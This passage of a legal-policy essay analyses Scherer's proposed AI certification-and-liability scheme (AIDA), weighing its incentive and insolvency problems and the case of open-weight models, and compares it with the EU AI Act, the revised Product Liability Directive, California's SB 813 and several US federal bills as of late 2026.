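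### Does lower liability reward safety?

Under AIDA, certification is worth most to developers whose systems cause the most damage without anyone being careless. Suppose certification costs $4 million, and one system is likely to cause $10 million of blameless damage while a safer rival is likely to cause $1 million. The first developer would save $6 million by getting certified and the second would lose $3 million, so only the developer of the riskier system would have a financial reason to apply.

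The scheme therefore depends on the agency to reject systems that are too dangerous. Lower liability rewards safety if the agency's standards measure it well, but rewards only passing the test if they measure something easier. In that case, the AI Now Institute's fear of box-ticking applies more strongly to AIDA than to a licensing regime, because a mistaken certificate also weakens the victims' lawsuits.

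The incentive weakens further once the developer has its certificate, because it is then liable only for negligence. Strict liability gives a company a reason to prevent any accident that costs less to prevent than to compensate, while negligence law requires only reasonable care. Scherer wrote that AIDA would help the prices of AI systems reflect their risks, but the price of a certified system would exclude the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

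The agency's accident reports would not correct this, because only successful negligence suits would trigger them. A run of accidents in which no one was negligent might be the best sign that the standard was too low, but it would produce no reports. One fix would be to have the compensation fund pay for those accidents too, and to charge higher fees for systems with worse records.

### When nobody can pay

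Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds a company's assets. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. A $300 million safety measure that halved the chance would prevent $500 million of expected damage but save the company only $50 million, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it. Switching from strict liability to negligence would not help, because even if buying the measure freed it from all liability, the company would save only $100 million.

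Joint and several liability helps somewhat, because it adds the assets of distributors and operators and gives them a reason to ask questions before they distribute or use an uncertified system. For certified systems, Scherer relied on a compensation fund, which the agency would have to keep large enough for the claims it anticipated. Carpenter's discussion of insurance shows why this is difficult. A simple insurance model combines how often an event happens with how much each one costs, and nobody knows the cost of a new kind of disaster. A fund built for ordinary claims would run out in a catastrophe, so AIDA relies almost entirely on voluntary testing to protect against the largest harms.

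### Was AI research as hard to see as Scherer feared?

Scherer described AI research as scattered and invisible, but he also predicted that large companies might lead the field, and for the most capable models he was right. Ramakrishnan writes that a handful of developers dominate the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that several of them work in partnership with a few cloud computing companies. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable frontier models in 2025, and a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that put the year's AI spending by large US technology companies above $700 billion, which is too much to hide.

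The concentration of AI development in a few companies makes an agency more practical than Scherer's list of difficulties implied. Carpenter thinks approval works best when there are few producers, and suggests that regulators might detect new models from the computing power and energy used in training. But concentration also makes regulatory capture more likely. Black and Murray warned in 2019 that if governments waited five to ten years to act on AI, as they had with the internet, a few companies would set the rules through private contracts.

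Developers of openly released models, however, publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can copy and alter them. Arbel and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is a file of about 140 gigabytes that anyone with an ordinary connection can download in little more than an hour. Training such a model takes a large company, but the $200 experiment shows that changing one can cost very little. The scattered and invisible work that Scherer described does exist, but much of it now begins after a large company has trained and released a model.

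AIDA handles this badly. If Meta's model had been certified, whoever removed its safeguards would have been strictly liable, while Meta would have been liable only for negligence. The person who removed them might be anonymous or have no money, and the compensation fund would not pay because the altered model would no longer be certified. If the agency extended Scherer's suggested ban on modifications by sellers to free releases, it would exclude open models from certification, since the freedom to modify them is much of their appeal.

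Victims' claims would then depend on whether the developer took reasonable care in releasing the model, which is the question Ramakrishnan wants courts to ask. A company that knows how cheaply others can remove its safeguards will find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

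## How do the EU AI Act and later laws echo or depart from it?

Several laws and bills written since 2016 share features with Scherer's AIDA, but that does not show that their drafters had read his article. Better evidence would be an acknowledgement from a drafter or a citation in the preparatory papers, such as the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act or the European Parliament's studies. A shared name is even weaker evidence than a shared feature. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, also called AIDA, was part of a bill that died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

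Wendehorst had a documented influence on EU proposals. Her *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the "frontend operator", who deploys an AI system, from the "backend operator", who controls its updates or cloud services. She developed the distinction, an expert group advising the Commission included it in a 2019 report, and Parliament adopted it in a draft law in 2020.

The AI Act also has a more obvious model than AIDA in the EU's existing product safety laws, which already required makers of machinery, toys and medical devices to show that their products met legal requirements. Wendehorst describes the Act's checks on AI systems as following those laws. Officials who started from them could have arrived at something like certification without drawing on Scherer's article.

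### The AI Act and AIDA compared

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, briefing last updated October 2026). In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) finds it unsurprising that lawmakers in Europe and the United States have turned to risk regulation, because AI arguably strains ordinary liability law. Scherer also saw this strain, but he still based his proposed scheme mainly on liability.

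| | AIDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines AI | The agency, with the legislature's approval | The legislature (Article 3) |
| What the rules cover | All AI in commercial sale or use | Banned practices (Article 5), high-risk uses (Article 6), some transparency duties (Article 50) and general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56) |
| Check before sale | Voluntary certification | Mandatory conformity assessment for high-risk systems (Article 43) |
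| Who assesses | Agency staff | Usually the provider itself; an outside body in some cases (Article 43) |
| Test environments | Closed, and exempt from strict liability | Supervised "sandboxes", with no exemption from liability (Article 57) |
| Computing power | A possible limit on exempt tests | A threshold for extra duties on general-purpose models (Article 51) |
| Systems already on the market | Presumed exempt if in commercial use 12 months before enactment | High-risk systems mostly exempt until their design changes significantly (Article 111) |
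| Main sanction | Strict, joint and several liability | Fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 99) |

Article 3 of the AI Act describes an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition also mentions "objectives", which are close to the "goals" that Scherer found hard to define, but requiring inference excludes his stamping machine. The Commission can issue guidelines on the definition but cannot change it. It can, however, add to the list of high-risk uses within set areas, and these additions take effect unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Scherer, by contrast, wanted the legislature to approve each change to the definition of AI.

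AIDA has only one category of AI, so the seller of an uncertified music recommender would face the same strict liability as the seller of an uncertified surgical robot. Under the AI Act, most systems need no assessment, but a company must have a high-risk system assessed before selling it. Wendehorst argues for treating systems differently in liability law too, because strict liability makes sense for things that often or severely injure people even when nobody has made a mistake. It would suit a large cleaning robot in a public square, but not a small robot vacuum cleaner.

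The Act's mandatory assessment also involves less scrutiny than the word "mandatory" may suggest. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, the provider carries out the assessment itself. According to Wendehorst, the Commission justified this in its 2021 proposal on the grounds that the sector was innovative and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. Scherer had the same worry about expertise but still wanted agency staff to run their own tests. A recruitment program could therefore pass the EU's compulsory assessment without any outside testing, whereas certification under AIDA, though optional, would always involve an independent test.

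The Act handles updates better than AIDA, which offers only a faster review for new versions. Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but Article 43 exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after sale if the provider specified them in advance and documented them. Scherer's outline does not settle whether a system that has learned since certification still counts as the certified version, although his own account of AI makes that question hard to avoid. The EU's exception covers only changes that a provider can foresee, so a system like C-Path, which was valuable because it found what nobody expected, could still cause trouble.

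The Act exempts most research and testing before sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. In a sandbox, where a national authority supervises the development and testing of new systems, a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still compensate anyone it injures. This protects bystanders better than AIDA's exemption for closed tests would, and they need more protection because the EU's tests can take place outside a closed environment.

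Scherer's proposal and the AI Act both use a computing threshold, but the thresholds have little else in common. Scherer's would only limit which tests were exempt, while the AI Act's applies to the total computation used to train a model. If a general-purpose model's training exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), Article 51 presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

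Scherer also worried that companies could avoid one country's rules by moving their programmers elsewhere. Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are established. A company that moved its programmers abroad would therefore still be covered if it kept selling to European customers.

The sanctions differ most. Under the EU AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million for a banned practice even if nobody was harmed. Under AIDA, the same company would owe nothing until somebody had a claim, but any damages would go to the victim, who receives no part of an EU fine.

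### The timetable in December 2026

The EU rules most comparable to AIDA's certification do not apply yet, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), less than a week before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin.

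| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most of the rules on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement of those that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus; marking of AI-generated content by systems sold before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a working sandbox |
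| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

Missing standards are a major reason for the delay. If a company follows the EU's official technical standards, its system is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research, the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

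AIDA's agency would also have to write standards, and Scherer knew how slow rulemaking can be. When the EU's standards were late, legislators gave companies more time. But if AIDA's liability rules took effect before the agency had published its standards, no new system could get a certificate and every new seller would face strict liability. Scherer did not say what should happen in the meantime. A sensible version of the statute would delay strict liability until the agency was ready to take applications.

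The postponement also widens the gap between the two exemptions for existing systems. Scherer set his cut-off a year before enactment, so a company could not escape the law by rushing a product to market once it learned of the bill. The EU's cut-off is the date the high-risk rules begin to apply, so a company that launches a recruitment program in November 2027 can put off the assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

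### Harms that AIDA leaves out

Wendehorst divides the dangers of AI into safety risks and fundamental-rights risks. Safety risks are death, injury and damage to property, and she adds damage to data and to other digital systems. Fundamental-rights risks include discrimination, manipulation and exploitation, and can extend to collective harms, such as damage to democracy. Almost all the stand-alone high-risk uses in the Commission's 2021 proposal, such as those in education, employment, policing and migration, concerned fundamental rights. The one clear exception was critical infrastructure.

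Scherer's three sample standards cover physical harm, goal alignment and human control. A recruitment program that favours men could meet all three if it injured nobody, ranked candidates as the employer wished and stopped when told to. AIDA's purpose clause, which refers to AI "aligned with human interests", is broad enough for an agency to add a standard on discrimination, but Scherer did not propose one.

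Strict liability for uncertified systems would not fill the gap by itself, because victims could still recover only for kinds of harm that the law compensates. Extending it to every economic loss would go too far. Wendehorst makes this objection to Parliament's 2020 draft, under which a candidate whom an AI system had rejected for good reasons could have demanded compensation for the lost job. She would rather make liability for such harms depend on a breach of another rule, such as a ban on discrimination or on certain AI practices.

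### Liability in the EU

That 2020 draft is the EU text closest to AIDA's liability scheme. Operators of listed high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, with no defence except force majeure (an extraordinary event beyond their control). Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault. Like AIDA, the draft had a harsher rule and a milder one, but the danger of the system decided which applied, so a company could not qualify for the milder rule by passing a test. The draft would also have required operators of high-risk systems to buy insurance, one of the alternatives Scherer had listed.

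Scherer's article also mentions the possibility of letting AI systems own assets and be sued, which would shield their owners from most suits unless the system had too little money. A 2017 European Parliament resolution floated a similar idea, "electronic personhood", and met strong resistance. Wendehorst objects on practical grounds that somebody would still have to fund or insure the machine, so making it a legal person would complicate matters without solving anything.

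The Commission chose a different route in its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept liability based on fault but made claims easier to prove. Victims would have gained access to evidence about high-risk systems, and courts could have presumed a causal link in some cases. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, described the proposal and a revised Product Liability Directive as the two parts of the EU's approach, and urged strict liability for general-purpose systems. The Commission withdrew the AI liability proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

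The revised Product Liability Directive did become law. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful, and when several companies are liable, each can owe the victim the full amount. But the victim still has to show a defect, which AIDA would not require for an uncertified system. The damage must also be a listed kind, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of private data, so the directive does not cover most harms to fundamental rights.

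This directive links safety rules to liability in the opposite way from AIDA. If a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. European companies therefore have a reason to avoid failing an assessment, but passing one does not generally reduce their liability or qualify them for a more lenient rule.

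### Certification as a shield in American bills

The American proposal most like AIDA came from California. MeriTalk reported that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued at an April 2025 event that an "entirely optional" certificate should help a developer show in a negligence suit that it had taken proper care. Private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations would issue the certificate. MeriTalk did not name a bill, but the description matches California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored.

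Accounts of the 2025 bill differ on how much protection the certificate would give. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called it an "immunity shield" against claims for personal injury and property damage, while the law firm Pillsbury described an affirmative defence to certain claims. A summary on the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50 mentions a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which, unlike full immunity, a victim could overcome by proving that the developer had been careless.

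All of these versions are more favorable to developers than AIDA. SB 813 would leave uncertified developers under ordinary tort law, which often already uses a negligence standard, and give certified developers more protection. Like AIDA, it rewards certification, but it adds no strict liability for uncertified developers. The certifiers would also be private, which makes the scheme closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets than to Scherer's agency. The Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier.

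The bill stalled in 2025. Freedman told Axios (*Bill spotlight*, 2025) that a new version would change the type of legal protection. The rewritten bill would set up a state commission on AI standards and a system of independent verification organisations (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). By late January 2026, it had cleared the appropriations committee five votes to two and was awaiting a full Senate vote.

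Fathom has had more success elsewhere, with weaker measures. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, an enacted law, only orders a legislative commission to study whether the state should have such verifiers and whether to license them, and to report by 1 November 2026. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme in which, according to Fathom, the verifiers assess products against standards set by the state. AIDA would instead have one agency both write the standards and test against them.

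### Liability without a certificate

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would not create an agency or a certificate. Developers would be liable for carelessness in design or warnings, and strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. Breaking a safety regulation would count as a defect, while a court could consider compliance but would not have to accept it as a defence, much as in the EU. The bill is broader than AIDA in that it lists financial, reputational and emotional injury among the harms victims could claim for. It would also let victims recover from the company that deployed a system if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

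The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, is closer to AIDA's harsher rule. It would make developers of the most capable models strictly, jointly and severally liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. The suggested threshold for covering a developer is 10²⁶ operations in training, ten times the EU's. No certificate could reduce a developer's liability. Unlike AIDA, the bill would exempt distributors and deployers.

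The bill takes its rule from the common law on abnormally dangerous activities, which is much older than AIDA, though the institute's publication of Conn's article about Scherer ten years earlier may suggest a connection. The bill also has no compensation fund or insurance requirement, so victims of the largest disasters would still depend on what the developers could pay. It is a template and has no force unless a state enacts it.

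### Power to block, and promises to audit

Three federal proposals go further than AIDA by allowing the government to stop a dangerous model. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, much as Tutt's agency would. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent verifiers for the testing that Scherer would assign to agency staff. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. Like AIDA, it combines official testing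 with liability, but a company could not choose between them and would have to meet the government's standards while still facing liability. The draft would also let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, a power AIDA does not include.

Outside audits are arriving sooner than any of this. The Illinois legislature passed a bill that ML Strategies (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. At the federal level, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to audits in an accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that the companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors. Like AIDA's certificate, the audit brings in an outsider without making approval a condition of sale. But the company chooses its own auditor, and the commitment does not change what a victim has to prove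 in court, though an auditor's warning that the company ignored would be strong evidence of negligence.
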